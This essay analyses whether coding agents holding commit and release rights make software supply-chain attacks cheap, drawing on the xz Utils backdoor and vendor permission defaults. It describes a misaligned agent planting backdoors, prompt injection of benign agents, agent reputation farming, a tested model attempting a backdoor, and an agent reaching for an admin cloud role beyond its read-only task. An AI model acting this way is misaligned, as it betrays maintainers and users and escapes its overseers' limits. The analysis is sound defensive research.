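# Do commit and release rights for coding agents remove the costliest step of a software supply-chain attack?

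## How a code change reaches users, and the argument about coding agents

A software supply-chain attack harms people by tampering with software they already trust. The attacker changes a program, or one of the libraries inside it, and routine updates carry the change to everyone who uses the program. The best-known recent attempt targeted xz Utils, a small compression library on nearly all Linux systems. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than a year gaining the right to change and release the code, then added a backdoor, a hidden way into the machines that ran it.

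Many developers now work with coding agents, which are AI systems that edit code, run commands and use developer services with little step-by-step direction. An agent needs permissions for this, and often gets them the day someone installs it. An agent acting against its users' interests might therefore start with roughly the access that Jia Tan ended up with. Whether it would depends on how software gets from a developer's editor to a user's machine, and on which permissions matter along the way.

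### From edit to installation

Suppose a developer fixes a bug in an open-source library for reading dates. She works in a copy of the project's repository, which holds its files and their history, and records the fix as a commit, a saved set of changes with a name and a time attached. As an outsider, she lacks commit rights, the permission to put changes into a project's main code without someone else merging them. She therefore opens a pull request, a proposed change that someone with those rights must accept. A maintainer (a person who holds commit or release rights and decides which changes enter the project) reads the fix, waits for the automated tests, and merges it.

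Users still have the old version at this point. To release the new one, the maintainer gives the current code a version number, and an automated system called a build pipeline, or CI/CD, tests the code, turns it into a package and often publishes it. The pipeline can attach a signature, which is cryptographic proof that the holder of a given key or identity approved a file, and a provenance attestation, which is a signed record of which source and which build pipeline produced the package. Both establish where a package came from, so both will be correct even if a maintainer merges and releases a harmful change in the normal way.

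The package then goes to a package registry, a public service such as npm (for JavaScript) or PyPI (for Python) from which developers' tools download packages. Developers don't choose most of these packages individually. The median JavaScript project on GitHub pulls in 755 packages indirectly, because other packages need them, according to *Et Tu, Agent?*, an essay by de la Garza, Aubakirova and Lackey (2026) for the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

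Linux users get much of their software by a longer route, through a distribution such as Debian or Fedora. A distribution is an operating system that repackages other projects' software. It takes the new version, usually rebuilds it, and tests it before shipping. Some safeguards work at this late stage. If the project has a reproducible build, meaning that anyone who repeats it from the same source gets an identical file, a stranger can rebuild the package and compare the result with the published one. A cooldown rule delays installing a new version until it has been public for a set time, which gives other people a chance to find problems first.

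An attacker can interfere at almost any point on this path. SLSA, a public standard that grades how well a build, or the handling of source code, resists tampering, labels these points A to I. Attacks at some of the later points require no rights in the project. SLSA's *Supply chain threats* gives the examples of a researcher who ran mirrors of popular registries that could have served malicious packages, and an attacker who uploaded a package with a name similar to that of the real one, Browserify. The worry about coding agents concerns the earliest points, where the harmful change comes from inside the project and SLSA offers the least protection. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations*, a working draft, says that SLSA's controls cannot directly prevent a producer from deliberately shipping harmful code. Users then need some other reason to trust the software, such as a large number of engaged users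 or a producer with a reputation to lose.

### Four permissions

People talk about "access" to a project as if it were one thing, and a lot of confusion about agents starts there.

Almost anyone can propose a change to a public project, but proposing one gives them no power over users. Merging a change requires commit rights. Triggering a release means starting the pipeline that builds and publishes the package. Publishing by hand means uploading a package directly to the registry with an account or a token (a string that works like a password), which doesn't require the pipeline.

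Release rights are the permission to publish a new version under the project's name, either by triggering a release pipeline or by uploading a package by hand. A pipeline can record which source it built from, but a package that someone uploads by hand need not match the source at all. In March 2026 an attacker who had taken over a maintainer's account published a malicious version of Axios, a very popular JavaScript library, without changing its source code, as de la Garza and colleagues describe. If a pipeline publishes every change that reaches the main code, anyone with commit rights can in practice also publish a release.

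Under the current standard, SLSA's *Source* requirements, an "untrusted person" may propose and review changes but may not approve them. At Level 4, the highest grade for source code, two trusted persons must agree to every change on a protected branch. A trusted person is by definition a human. Automation has a separate role, the "trusted robot", which acts in "explicitly defined contexts" and whose identity and code no one can influence unilaterally. A project may permanently exempt such a robot from two-party review. The standard gives Dependabot, a GitHub tool that updates a project's dependencies, as an example.

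A coding agent fits this scheme badly. Its work is open-ended, and what it does depends on the text it reads, some of which strangers wrote, so calling it a trusted robot stretches the definition a good deal. Under the stricter working draft on threats, two humans should review a change even when a robot wrote it. But in many projects nobody considers the agent's role, because nobody can see the agent. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million repositories, describes many agents as "silent" because they modify code under the developer's own identity and leave no marker. The repository's access controls therefore treat such an agent as the trusted person.

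### The six steps and the four premises

An attack from inside a project, of the kind Jia Tan carried out, has six steps:

1. Choose a target, ideally a chokepoint repository, meaning one whose releases reach a very large number of machines or other projects.
2. Obtain the rights to merge and release.
3. Write the harmful change and hide it.
4. Release it.
5. Get it through downstream checks, such as a distribution's tests.
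6. Stay unnoticed until someone uses it.

The argument about coding agents is that obtaining rights, once the expensive part, now costs a disloyal agent nothing. Spelled out, it needs four premises:

1. Obtaining rights was the costliest step.
2. Agents receive comparable rights by default.
3. The other steps are cheap for a capable agent.
4. Downstream defenses do not restore the lost cost.

If all of them hold, an agent could do for very little what took a patient human attacker years. Each has a soft spot.

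Token theft challenges the premise that getting commit and release rights has historically been the hardest step of an attack. Someone who steals a maintainer's token also skips the years of trust-building, and doesn't need a coding agent to do it. So perhaps getting rights was only hard for an attacker who wanted to keep them quietly for a long time. Those years can also earn an attacker more than permissions. *ARMS* (2025), a proposal for measuring the reputation of open-source contributors, separates attacks through a supply chain's artifacts from attacks through its actors, and points out that projects routinely grow by bringing in new maintainers. Jia Tan joined a project that way and gained a good reputation along with the permissions. People read a trusted colleague's changes less suspiciously. An agent may receive the permissions without the reputation, in which case it has skipped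 only part of the work.

Reviewers may be lenient with a coding agent's changes simply because they are tired. Gumbley and Ryan, in *Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply Chain*, warn of "approval fatigue", where developers come to trust an assistant's output without checking it.

The premise about default rights depends mostly on the word "comparable". An agent that works as its user has its user's rights, and most developers do not maintain anything that reaches millions of machines. Jia Tan chose a project that many systems depended on and then earned the rights to it, whereas an agent starts with rights to whatever repository it is used in. The comparison therefore holds only if agents work in the few repositories with that kind of reach and have permission to merge or release there.

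Of the remaining steps, writing the harmful change would probably take little effort, since coding agents are best at writing code. Staying unnoticed until the backdoor is useful to someone seems like a different sort of task. It can take months, and someone must still be able to reach the affected machines afterward.

The premise about defenses is only that they do not make an attack slow, risky or short-lived again, even if they stop some attacks. Defenses that had any of these effects would make the premise false, even if they missed some attacks. Review before the merge deserves only modest credit, because the SLSA draft lists reviewers tricked by an attacker, and reviewers who approve without looking, as threats that the standard does not currently address.

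### Who makes the argument, and who resists it

Several people with different stakes in the argument each support part of it. De la Garza and colleagues supply the contrast that makes it persuasive. They write that attackers once spent two years earning trust at xz, whereas a campaign can now cross five software ecosystems in eight days. Their firm has invested in Socket, which sells detection of malicious packages, and their essay promotes Socket at length. More importantly, their cases do not involve agents with maintainers' rights. The attackers used stolen tokens and accounts, and the agents appear mainly as careless users that install malicious packages. The broadest permissions they describe for agents are installing dependencies, running builds and opening pull requests, which only propose changes.

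The essay also weakens the premise about defenses, presumably unintentionally, by reporting that Socket flagged the malicious Axios dependency within six minutes of its publication. If detection that fast were in general use, downstream checks would restore much of the difficulty for attackers.

Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer (2026) give better support for the premise about default rights in *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment*. They work at German research centers and present their own sandbox, so they too are proposing a solution to the problem they describe. It is hard to dispute their central observation that an agent running in the user's environment on a personal laptop has the same access as the user, and could therefore find and use login credentials. They say that asking the user to confirm each command is effective, but that most developers would sooner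 or later give in and choose "allow all". Gumbley and Ryan, who work at the consultancy Thoughtworks, add that developers tend to hold elevated privileges, so a compromised assistant could move from a laptop into production systems.

Official guidance supports part of this argument. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom write that an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk" it can introduce. They tell organizations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk tasks. They also say that organizations often grant permissions too broadly at the design stage. Google has warned that AI coding tools significantly expand supply-chain risk (Coker, 2026, *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google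 Warns*). The official guidance suggests that excessive rights are common enough for governments to warn about them, but neither the agencies nor Google claim that an agent could repeat the xz attack with little effort.

The main opposing argument comes from open-source foundations. In *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI*, Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson (2026) argue that AI "does not change the fundamentals of open source security". They say that least privilege, the practice of giving each user or program only the rights its task requires, still works, and that AI changes the speed of everything. On this view, giving an agent release rights is an old mistake with a known remedy. Even so, Techzine reported that Robinson considered a major incident likely before the end of 2026. Their argument is sound wherever projects apply least privilege to agents, so the disagreement is largely an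 empirical one about how projects set agents up.

Generous default rights also long predate agents. Companies normally give new programmers commit access on their first day, as Kaplan-Moss (2009) observed in *On commit bits*. But a hostile employee has to get hired first, so the company vets people before giving them access. With an agent, the nearest equivalent is the decision to trust the vendor and its model, which a developer can make in a few minutes.

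### Whose attack it is

"A coding agent attacks the supply chain" can describe three quite different situations, and the four premises bear on them differently.

In one case, the agent itself pursues harm. Vyskočil and colleagues call this the "evil agent risk", where the model acts on bad intentions that nobody gave it. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance also separates misaligned goals from manipulation by outsiders. Its example is an agent that disables security updates to avoid restarts because it must maximize a system's uptime. The full argument describes this case, and all four premises must hold for it. The agent must have useful rights and be able to plan and conceal the whole attack without a human partner. An agent that intends harm may still lack the rights. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) describes an agent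 that had to submit its malicious code as a pull request, which a person read and exposed.

In another, an outsider steers a benign agent, usually by prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text that the agent will read. Security engineers call the result a "confused deputy", because a trusted program uses its rights on behalf of someone who lacks them. The official guidance notes that the logs then look legitimate, which delays detection. The premise about default rights matters most here. The outsider needs no reputation in the project, only a way to get text to the agent. The agent's ability matters less, since a human can do the planning. Such attempts do occur, but they are still rare compared with harmless uses of hidden text. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) classified hidden text addressed to agents on GitHub and counted 43 attacks, against 345 defensive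 uses and 1,519 cases of projects directing or coordinating their own agents. Of the attacks, 44% tried to steal the agent's secrets. Those secrets can include the tokens used to publish packages, so even an agent with modest duties may give away release rights.

Finally, an outsider can use an agent to earn rights by building a reputation. Default permissions are irrelevant here because the outsider's agent has none in the target project, but the agent changes how much effort it takes to earn them. Techdirt's *Why Powerful But Hard To Detect Backdoors Could Become A Routine Problem* quotes a post on the site Fastcode claiming that language models shrink three years of reputation-building to months or even weeks. The quoted passages include no example of a project where this has happened, so the claim is best read as a forecast. A case from February 2026 suggests how it might begin. An agent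 calling itself "Kai Gritun" wrote to the maintainer of PouchDB, a JavaScript database, offering its services and citing at least six merged pull requests elsewhere. The maintainer's employer, again Socket, warned of "reputation farming", according to CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026).

Restricting the permissions of a project's own agents does nothing to stop an outsider of this sort. Protection depends on the maintainers' judgment about whose changes to accept and whom to promote. A policy proposed within the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2026) would by default bar contributions with no human in the loop from the foundation's own projects, with exceptions for existing bots and for workflows that a project defines itself.

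## xz Utils, 2021 to 2024: the price of winning commit and release rights

Jia Tan is the best-documented example of an outsider who earned commit and release rights by building a reputation. The case is usually summarized as two years of patience, but the hours of work and the level of skill involved give less support to the premise that obtaining rights was the most demanding step.

### From the first patch to release rights

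The GitHub account JiaT75 dates from January 2021. On 29 October 2021 its owner sent the xz mailing list a first patch, which added a small settings file for text editors. Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) traces the series of harmless patches that followed. The academic study *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (April 2024) treats this trust-building as the first stage of the attack and reports no known malicious content in the early contributions. By late April 2022 Lasse Collin, who had maintained xz since 2009 as an unpaid hobby, had accepted four of the patches.

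Then strangers began to complain. Someone called Jigar Kumar wrote that patches "spend years on this mailing list" and later that Collin had lost interest. Securelist's *Assessing the Y, and How, of the XZ Utils incident*, an analysis from the security company Kaspersky, lists six such messages between April and June. A second stranger, Dennis Ens, asked in May whether the Java version of xz still had a maintainer. In June, after Collin had mentioned long-term mental health problems on the list, Ens told him to be aware of his limits and hand one of the two projects to someone else.

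Both people were probably invented. Cox cites the journalist Brian Krebs, who observed that many of the email addresses involved appear nowhere else on the internet, even in data breaches. The Intercept's *The Other Players Who Helped (Almost) Make the World’s Biggest Backdoor Hack* adds that the encryption keys on some of the accounts were at most a few days old when their owners first posted, although a user can create a new key for an old address. Securelist points to similar spelling and grammar mistakes in the messages of Kumar, Ens and Jia Tan. This evidence is all circumstantial, and *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025), the fullest software-engineering study of the case, found no direct links between the accounts.

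The pressure campaign, which took something like eight emails, may have hurried a decision that Collin was making anyway, although Cox concludes that "It worked." Collin first wrote on 19 May that Jia Tan might get a bigger role, when he had seen only a few complaints from Kumar and one polite question from Ens. The harshest messages came in June. Collin also wanted help already. A forum user, Thorned_Rose, quotes a message in which Collin says he had long thought about finding a co-maintainer, but that the person would need skill, time and lasting interest. Jia Tan appeared to have all three, and on 29 June Collin called him "practically a co-maintainer already".

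Jia Tan gained these rights in stages over the following months, and the sources disagree about when the last one, the right to make releases, came. Cox counts version 5.4.2 as the account's first release. Jia Tan tagged that version, marking its point in the code's history, on 18 March 2023. But Collin wrote in his review notes on Tukaani, the project's site, that he created and signed the 5.4.2 archive himself. The first archives Jia Tan made were for versions 5.2.12 and 5.4.3, and Fedora picked up 5.4.3 on 4 May 2023. Przymus and Durieux date the first release much earlier, to 13 December 2022, which looks like a mistake because Collin signed the XZ Utils announcement of that version.

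| Date | Event | Time since first patch |
|---|---|---|
| 29 October 2021 | First patch | – |
| 30 December 2022 | Jia Tan merges changes directly (commit rights) | 14 months |
| 18 March 2023 | Jia Tan tags version 5.4.2 (release rights, on Cox's dating) | 16.5 months |
| 4 May 2023 at the latest | First archives that Jia Tan built and signed | 18 months |
| 24 February 2024 | Backdoored version 5.6.0 | 28 months |

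The attacker spent about 60% of the time getting the rights and then held them for 11 months, or nearly 10 if we count release rights only from the first archive.

### Eleven months with the rights

Very little of what Jia Tan did in those months looks like an attack, even in retrospect. Collin's month-by-month notes on the commits list mostly tests and long runs of documentation updates in early 2023, a set of new command-line options in the summer, and work on faster checksum code in the autumn. Przymus and Durieux classified every line Jia Tan changed and found more documentation and translation than source code. Jia Tan also announced releases and answered questions on GitHub, and was more active at this than Collin.

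The identifiable preparation for the backdoor took only a few days. On 20 March 2023 Jia Tan had the bug reports from oss-fuzz, Google's automated testing service, sent to himself. In June an account called Hans Jansen proposed a speed improvement, which Collin reworked and Jia Tan merged. It introduced a feature that the backdoor later depended on. In July Jia Tan changed how oss-fuzz built the library, which reduced outside visibility into it, and on 19 January 2024 he moved the project's website to a place he controlled. Cox points out that several of these changes could be innocent on their own. Jansen's involvement is harder to explain as innocent, because the account did nothing else in the project and came back in March 2024 to promote the backdoored version.

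The attacker may have waited because he was still writing the backdoor. He may also have been waiting for a good date. Przymus and Durieux note that the backdoored release came shortly before planned releases of Red Hat's and Debian's systems. Or he may not yet have had all the control he wanted. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) divides the case into legitimate contributions, escalation of control, and deployment, and dates the end of the escalation to early 2024, long after Jia Tan could publish releases.

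Securelist notes that the malicious commits came at hours when Jia Tan did not normally work, which could mean that the work was rushed or that someone else was using the account. In one of its scenarios, Jia Tan was a real contributor who had earned the role honestly, and a small team got hold of him in early 2024. The attackers would then not have spent two years building trust, and the first premise would be false. Jansen's patches count against this scenario if Jansen belonged to the operation, because it would then have begun by June 2023 at the latest.

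No source settles the question, but at least some of the wait must have been a choice, because an attacker who needed only permission could have published a harmful version in the spring of 2023. Waiting was also risky. The backdoor reached its target, the remote-login program sshd, through a component called systemd, and in late January 2024 people began to discuss removing systemd's dependence on xz. Cox reports a researcher's speculation that this forced the attacker to hurry.

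### How much work it was

Published counts allow a rough estimate of the hours Jia Tan worked. *Beneath the Mask* (Nealon, 2025) finds that Jia Tan wrote 17.38% of the repository's 2,854 commits, or about 500. Many were small documentation changes and some were substantial code. If each took one to three hours, including testing and discussion, the total is 500 to 1,500 hours. Przymus and Durieux's dataset has 2,944 GitHub events and 307 mailing-list messages from everyone in the project. If half were Jia Tan's, at ten minutes each, they add about 270 hours. Work on other projects probably adds little, because Securelist's total for all projects, including xz, is only "over 500 patches".

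The estimate is therefore about 800 to 1,800 hours, or five months to a year of full-time work for one engineer, spread over 28 months. The hours per commit are an assumption, and doubling them would raise the estimate considerably. Commit times provide an independent check. Bachmeyer (2024), in *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*, found that about 85% of Jia Tan's commits fell within the same five hours of the day, with Sundays mostly free. Five hours a day, six days a week, for the 121 weeks from first patch to backdoored release comes to about 3,600 hours. This is a rough upper limit because it assumes that Jia Tan spent all of those hours on xz.

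Most of the visible work also seems to have come after Collin had decided to share the project. When he called Jia Tan practically a co-maintainer, he added that not much had happened in the repository yet. Jia Tan had helped off the mailing list too, in ways outsiders can't measure, but winning commit rights may have taken only a few hundred hours.

Those hours required only a competent programmer. Collin judged most of the commits "OK", and the exceptions were ordinary: a memory leak, a fix in January 2023 that broke something else until November, and some additions that Collin thought useless but accepted because Jia Tan kept insisting. Przymus and Durieux note that Jia Tan already used spelling checkers and apparently automatic translation to find things to contribute, and they expect language models to make such contributions even easier.

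The backdoor took a different kind of work. Only eight commits were malicious, but that count is a poor measure of the effort behind them. Schneier on Security's *XZ Utils Backdoor* (2024) describes the backdoor as "incredibly complex", and when The Intercept wrote about the case, specialists were still working out what the code could do. Its designer had to understand how xz is built and how sshd checks a login. He also had to know that sshd does not use xz by itself, but that some distributions modify it in a way that brings xz in. There is no public record of how long this took. If two specialists worked on it for three months, they would have spent about 900 hours, which falls within the range for all of Jia Tan's visible work on xz. Far fewer people could have built the backdoor than could have done that visible work.

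Securelist also compares the xz attack with earlier supply-chain attacks. In the attack on SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software, the intruders covertly got into the company's development systems and stayed there. Befriending a maintainer takes much less technical skill. The first premise is therefore doubtful if the measure is labor and probably false if it is skill, although winning trust was the slowest step.

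A serious counterargument is that xz is the attempt that nearly worked. Securelist reports that the Open Source Security Foundation had identified similar approaches to other projects. If the same people courted ten maintainers to win over one, gaining the rights at xz took ten times the effort that the xz repository shows. Nobody outside the operation knows how many they courted. Designing the backdoor would also have been wasted work if the courtship had failed, but an attacker can postpone that work until they have the rights. The 11-month wait is consistent with Jia Tan having done so.

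### Why it took 14 months, and why it did not take longer

Some people get the same permission much faster. Nealon compared xz with 19 similar projects and looked for newcomers who began merging their own pull requests without anyone else's review. Jia Tan first did this 10 months after writing his first commit, and did it 24 times in all. (Nealon counts from January 2022, not from the first patch on the mailing list, to the first such merge in December.) At PCRE2, a text-matching library, one newcomer started after 2 months and did it 43 times. At the Linux audit project, another started after 20 months and did it only 3 times.

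The fast newcomer at PCRE2 had met the outgoing maintainer in person, and Nealon could confirm that the newcomer worked for a large American technology company. The slow one also used a corporate email address, so having a known employer does not guarantee quick acceptance. Still, Jia Tan probably needed months partly because nobody could look up who they were, and they had to offer a long record of good work instead. Language models could reduce the hours of work needed to build such a record, but they would do less to shorten the months, which depend on how quickly a maintainer comes to rely on a stranger.

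Collin's situation made commit and release rights easier to win. Przymus and Durieux think the attacker probably chose xz partly because it had a single developer, little traffic, and about ten active people in its chat channel. A larger project would have had other maintainers to convince, any of whom might have asked for a video call. The attacker also benefited from Collin following the standard advice for overloaded maintainers. In the Debian mailing-list thread *Validating tarballs against git repositories* (2024), Russ Allbery wrote that Collin "tried to do exactly what we advise people in this situation to do", which is to find a co-maintainer and not hold up work for lack of time to check everything in detail.

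### What trust added to permission

Commit rights let Jia Tan change the code, but this attack also required release rights. According to Tukaani's *xz backdoor*, Collin's statement on the incident, the part that activated the backdoor was only in the release archives and never in the public repository. Jia Tan also needed people to accept the releases.

Collin did keep checking Jia Tan's code. All through 2023 he cleaned it up within days and reverted some of it. The release of version 5.4.5 later that year shows most clearly how trust affected his decisions. Collin noticed that the release archive, the kind of file that would carry the backdoor a few months later, recorded the wrong file owners and permissions. The likely cause was a simple mistake with a build command, but Jia Tan would not admit to one, though that would have been the easiest way to stop the questions. Collin compared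 the archive with one he had made himself, found nothing else wrong, and let the release go ahead. That was reasonable with a colleague who had done two years of good work, but he might have decided differently if a stranger had given the same evasive answer.

Jia Tan's standing also meant that warnings would reach him. In November 2022 Collin replaced his own address for bug reports with one that reached both of them, and Jia Tan later put his own address in the template for reporting issues on GitHub. He also had a say in how quickly security flaws should become public. Collin thought 21 to 30 days was appropriate, but Jia Tan wanted to keep 90, and the project did. Jia Tan did not have sole control. Collin still received mail at the shared address, and only Collin had access to the main Tukaani site and the original copy of the repository. Jia Tan could access only what was on GitHub,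 including the part of the website he had moved there. But he would probably have heard early if anyone had found something odd, and he could have been the one to answer.

Distributions also trusted Jia Tan's releases without knowing Jia Tan. When Fedora moved to version 5.4.3 in May 2023, the new archive was signed with a key that Fedora had not used for xz before. Fedora's changelog records the switch: "Update the pubkey which appears to have changed." Persson, writing on a Fedora mailing list, later traced Jia Tan's key in the package to that update. The packager had good reason to accept the key, since Jia Tan was by then a publicly named maintainer of xz. By the time of the backdoored release, the key had already been used to sign a series of good releases.

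A coding agent that can publish in its user's name would have the user's credibility with distributions without having earned it, because distributions see only the user's name and key.

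## What coding agents are allowed to do in a repository

Whether an agent can act under a maintainer's name depends mostly on where it runs. A hosted agent runs on a company's servers and accesses the repository through its own identity, with assigned permissions. A local agent runs on the developer's computer, where her keys and tokens are saved, and usually acts under her name. GitHub's Copilot coding agent is hosted, while Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex come in both forms. Default permissions vary widely, even between the hosted and local forms of the same product.

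Most of the differences concern branches, which are separate lines of changes within one repository. Developers usually work on side branches and merge finished work into the default branch, often named "main", from which the project makes its releases. Pushing means uploading commits to a branch of the shared repository. An agent has commit rights if it can push to the default branch, whereas one that can push only to side branches can only propose changes.

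### Hosted agents

Copilot has the narrowest permissions of the agents that write to a repository directly. In GitHub's description, a developer assigns it an issue, and it writes the code in a temporary environment behind a firewall and opens a pull request. According to GitHub's documentation from mid-2025, Copilot can push only to branches whose names begin with "copilot/", responds only to people with write access, and can't approve or merge pull requests or mark its own drafts as ready for review. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, repeated the branch limit in 2026 in *Responsible use of GitHub Copilot coding agent on GitHub.com* and added that the agent has no access to other repositories. Outside those branches, the agent has read-only access to the repository, according to Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*.

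Pushing to a side branch often starts a build pipeline, which may hold tokens and other secrets. GitHub therefore treats Copilot like an outside contributor to an open-source project, and by default no pipeline runs on its changes until a person approves it. This also delays test results for Copilot's users. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) introduced a setting that lets administrators remove the approval step. Removing it adds little risk in a repository whose test pipeline holds no secrets, but if every pipeline can read the project's publishing token, code that nobody has read could run with access to the token used to publish releases.

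Many projects require someone other than the author to approve a change. If a coding agent has its own identity and is listed as the author, the developer who requested the change can approve it, so a rule meant to involve two people needs only one. GitHub closed this gap for Copilot by barring developers from approving pull requests they asked it to make, according to TechTarget's *New GitHub Copilot agent edges into DevOps*.

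OpenAI restricts the hosted version of Codex mainly by withholding secrets and network access from the agent. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two phases. Setup code runs first, with network access and any secrets the user has configured. The system then removes the secrets, and the agent works offline unless someone has allowed internet access for that environment. An agent working offline therefore has neither a publishing token nor a connection to publish over. According to OpenAI's *Admin Setup*, people who already have access to the repository can push the agent's changes as a pull request. OpenAI's *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan* states that the hosted version is off for companies on the Enterprise plan until they enable it.

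The connection between Codex and GitHub carries broader rights than this. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Agent unable to write to GitHub*, a user asked why the agent could not open a pull request even though the connector had read and write access to code, pull requests and workflows, the files that define pipelines. This is a single support question, and a bug may have caused the problem. Still, GitHub grants rights to the vendor's connector, and the vendor's software controls how many of them the agent can use. Chico State, a California university, tells its developers that Codex uses short-lived tokens and remains subject to the repository's existing permissions and branch protection.

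Anthropic documents a similar gap for the version of Claude Code that runs inside a project's pipeline on GitHub. An administrator has to install it and accept a fixed set of permissions shared by all of Anthropic's GitHub features. Anthropic's *Claude Code GitHub Actions* lists these permissions, which include write access to the repository's contents, pull requests, pipelines and the files that define those pipelines. The action (GitHub's term for a pipeline add-on) relies on only three: contents, issues and pull requests. GitHub doesn't let anyone accept part of the set, so an organization that wants the smaller one has to create its own app. Even the smaller set includes write access to contents, which on GitHub allows pushing to any unprotected branch and creating the tags and releases from which many pipelines publish.

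By default, the action does much less than these permissions allow. It starts when someone with write access mentions @claude in an issue or pull request, and it rejects requests from other bots. It commits its changes to a new branch and leaves a person to open the pull request. But its pushes can start pipelines, because it uses the token of Anthropic's app by default. Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections* explains that an app's token can trigger further pipelines, while most operations that use a pipeline's built-in token don't, to prevent endless loops.

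A project can give the same agent much less access. In a staging repository of OpenWrt, a Linux system for routers, the *Claude Code Review* settings file gives Claude read-only access to the code, so it can't push anything. It can comment on a pull request when an owner, member or collaborator asks for a review.

### Local agents

A local agent runs with its user's privileges, so it needs no permission from GitHub (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell*, 2026). Those privileges may extend well beyond the repository. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes one such case. Someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a cloud role with full administrative control before an automated check stopped it.

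A layer of software between the agent and the machine decides which commands run. In Claude Code, this layer used to work mostly by asking the user for permission. In Manual mode, the agent can read files freely but needs permission for most edits, commands and network access. In August 2026, Anthropic began starting new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans in auto mode, where a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. The first session after installation may still start in Manual mode on these plans. Enterprise customers stayed in Manual mode by default, with a change planned.

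Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists many actions that the classifier blocks, including deploying to production, granting people access to a repository, disabling automated checks, and posting a comment that makes another bot merge or deploy. The rules on commit rights look strict. The agent may not approve its own pull request or merge one that no human has approved.

Auto mode allows pushes to any branch of the repository the agent is working in, including the default branch, according to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*. The classifier still blocks pushes that overwrite history or would leak secrets, and it separately evaluates pushes to side branches with names such as "production" or "release". But an ordinary push to an unprotected default branch puts the agent's change into the main code just as a merge would, without a pull request for anyone to approve. A maintainer with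 a Pro subscription can give the agent these commit rights without ever deciding to.

This default loosened during 2026. In June, *Claude Code Auto Mode*, a page on a personal website, listed pushing to main among the actions the classifier blocked. Anthropic later allowed routine pushes to the default branch, and version 2.1.211 extended the permission to all branches. The same version removed a setting that had treated "main" and "master" as protected unless the user named other branches. Users can still add a rule that makes Claude Code ask before every push. Telling the agent in conversation not to push is less reliable, because the software shortens long conversations and may drop the instruction.

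Release rights are harder for the agent to obtain. The classifier initially treats only the working directory and the repository's configured remote copies as trusted, so it would probably block an unrequested upload to a public package registry. The user can override most blocks by specifically describing the action in her message, but she can't override hard rules, such as the one against sending private data elsewhere. A maintainer who tells the agent to publish a particular version therefore gives it release rights for that step, provided that her token is on the machine.

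Codex is much more restricted on a developer's machine. By default, the operating system keeps it from writing outside the project's folder, and its commands have no network access. The folder where Git stores the project's history is read-only. Codex can therefore edit code, but it needs approval to commit and again to push. The user can let a second model review these requests. The user can also remove both the sandbox, which limits what the agent can reach, and the approvals with a single option, "yolo" for short, which OpenAI marks "not recommended".

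The table shows what each agent can do before anyone changes its settings. Claude Code's local entry assumes auto mode.

| Agent | Propose a change | Merge into the main code | Trigger a release | Publish by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, hosted | Yes, from its own branches | No | No; pipelines wait for a person | No |
| Codex, hosted | Yes, through its user | No | No | No; offline and without secrets |
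| Claude Code, GitHub action | Yes; a person usually opens the pull request | Not in normal use, though its app can write to unprotected branches | Possible if a push to a side branch or a new tag starts one | Only if the project supplies a token |
| Claude Code, local | Yes | Yes, by pushing to an unprotected default branch | Yes, if such a push starts one; other deployments need a specific request | Probably only on a specific request, with the user's token |
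| Codex, local | With approval | With approval and the user's rights | With approval and the user's rights | With approval and the user's token |

### How people change the settings

Many users loosen these defaults. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips almost all checks. It recommends this mode only for isolated containers and virtual machines, and some of those sessions presumably run in containers. But 62% of users have used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly any command.

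Broad approvals appear to be uncommon in public repositories. For *Scanning the Harness* (2026), Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues examined 2,660 agent setups on GitHub. They found that 2.5% had settings that approve broad command execution, 3.8% had reusable instructions with similarly broad approvals, and 6.2% had at least one of the two. The sample came from projects that advertise or share agent tooling, and the researchers measured only what the files declare, not what the agents did.

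The most likely reason for the difference is that people keep permissive settings in personal files, which never reach a public repository. Claude Code encourages this by ignoring a project's settings file if it would turn on auto mode or the mode without checks. This is sensible because a stranger's repository could otherwise loosen the agent's restrictions on the machine of anyone who opened it. As a result, people who depend on a library can read its code and pipeline files, but they can't tell what its maintainer lets an agent do, including whether it can push.

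Auto mode may restrict coding agents more than the most permissive users did. While it is on, it suspends those users' broadest approval rules, because they would let commands skip the classifier. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant prompts were driving its engineers to bypass the checks. The new default gives agents fewer permissions if their users had already bypassed the checks, but more if their users used to read every prompt before a push.

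### What the repository can refuse

A developer can switch off every restriction on her own machine, but only a repository administrator can switch off those on the server. On GitHub, an administrator can protect a branch so that the server rejects direct pushes and accepts changes only through pull requests that meet certain conditions, such as passing tests or a set number of approvals. This restricts local agents as well as hosted ones, because the server applies the same conditions regardless of who or what wrote the change. If the default branch is protected, Claude Code can't push to it even though its own rules permit that. Its changes must go through pull requests, where its rule against merging without approval applies.

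New repositories have no such protection until someone adds it. Some configurations also exempt administrators, and in a small project the administrator is often the person running the agent. The argument therefore depends heavily on how many widely used projects protect their default branch without exemptions, and that number can't be found in the vendors' lists of permissions.

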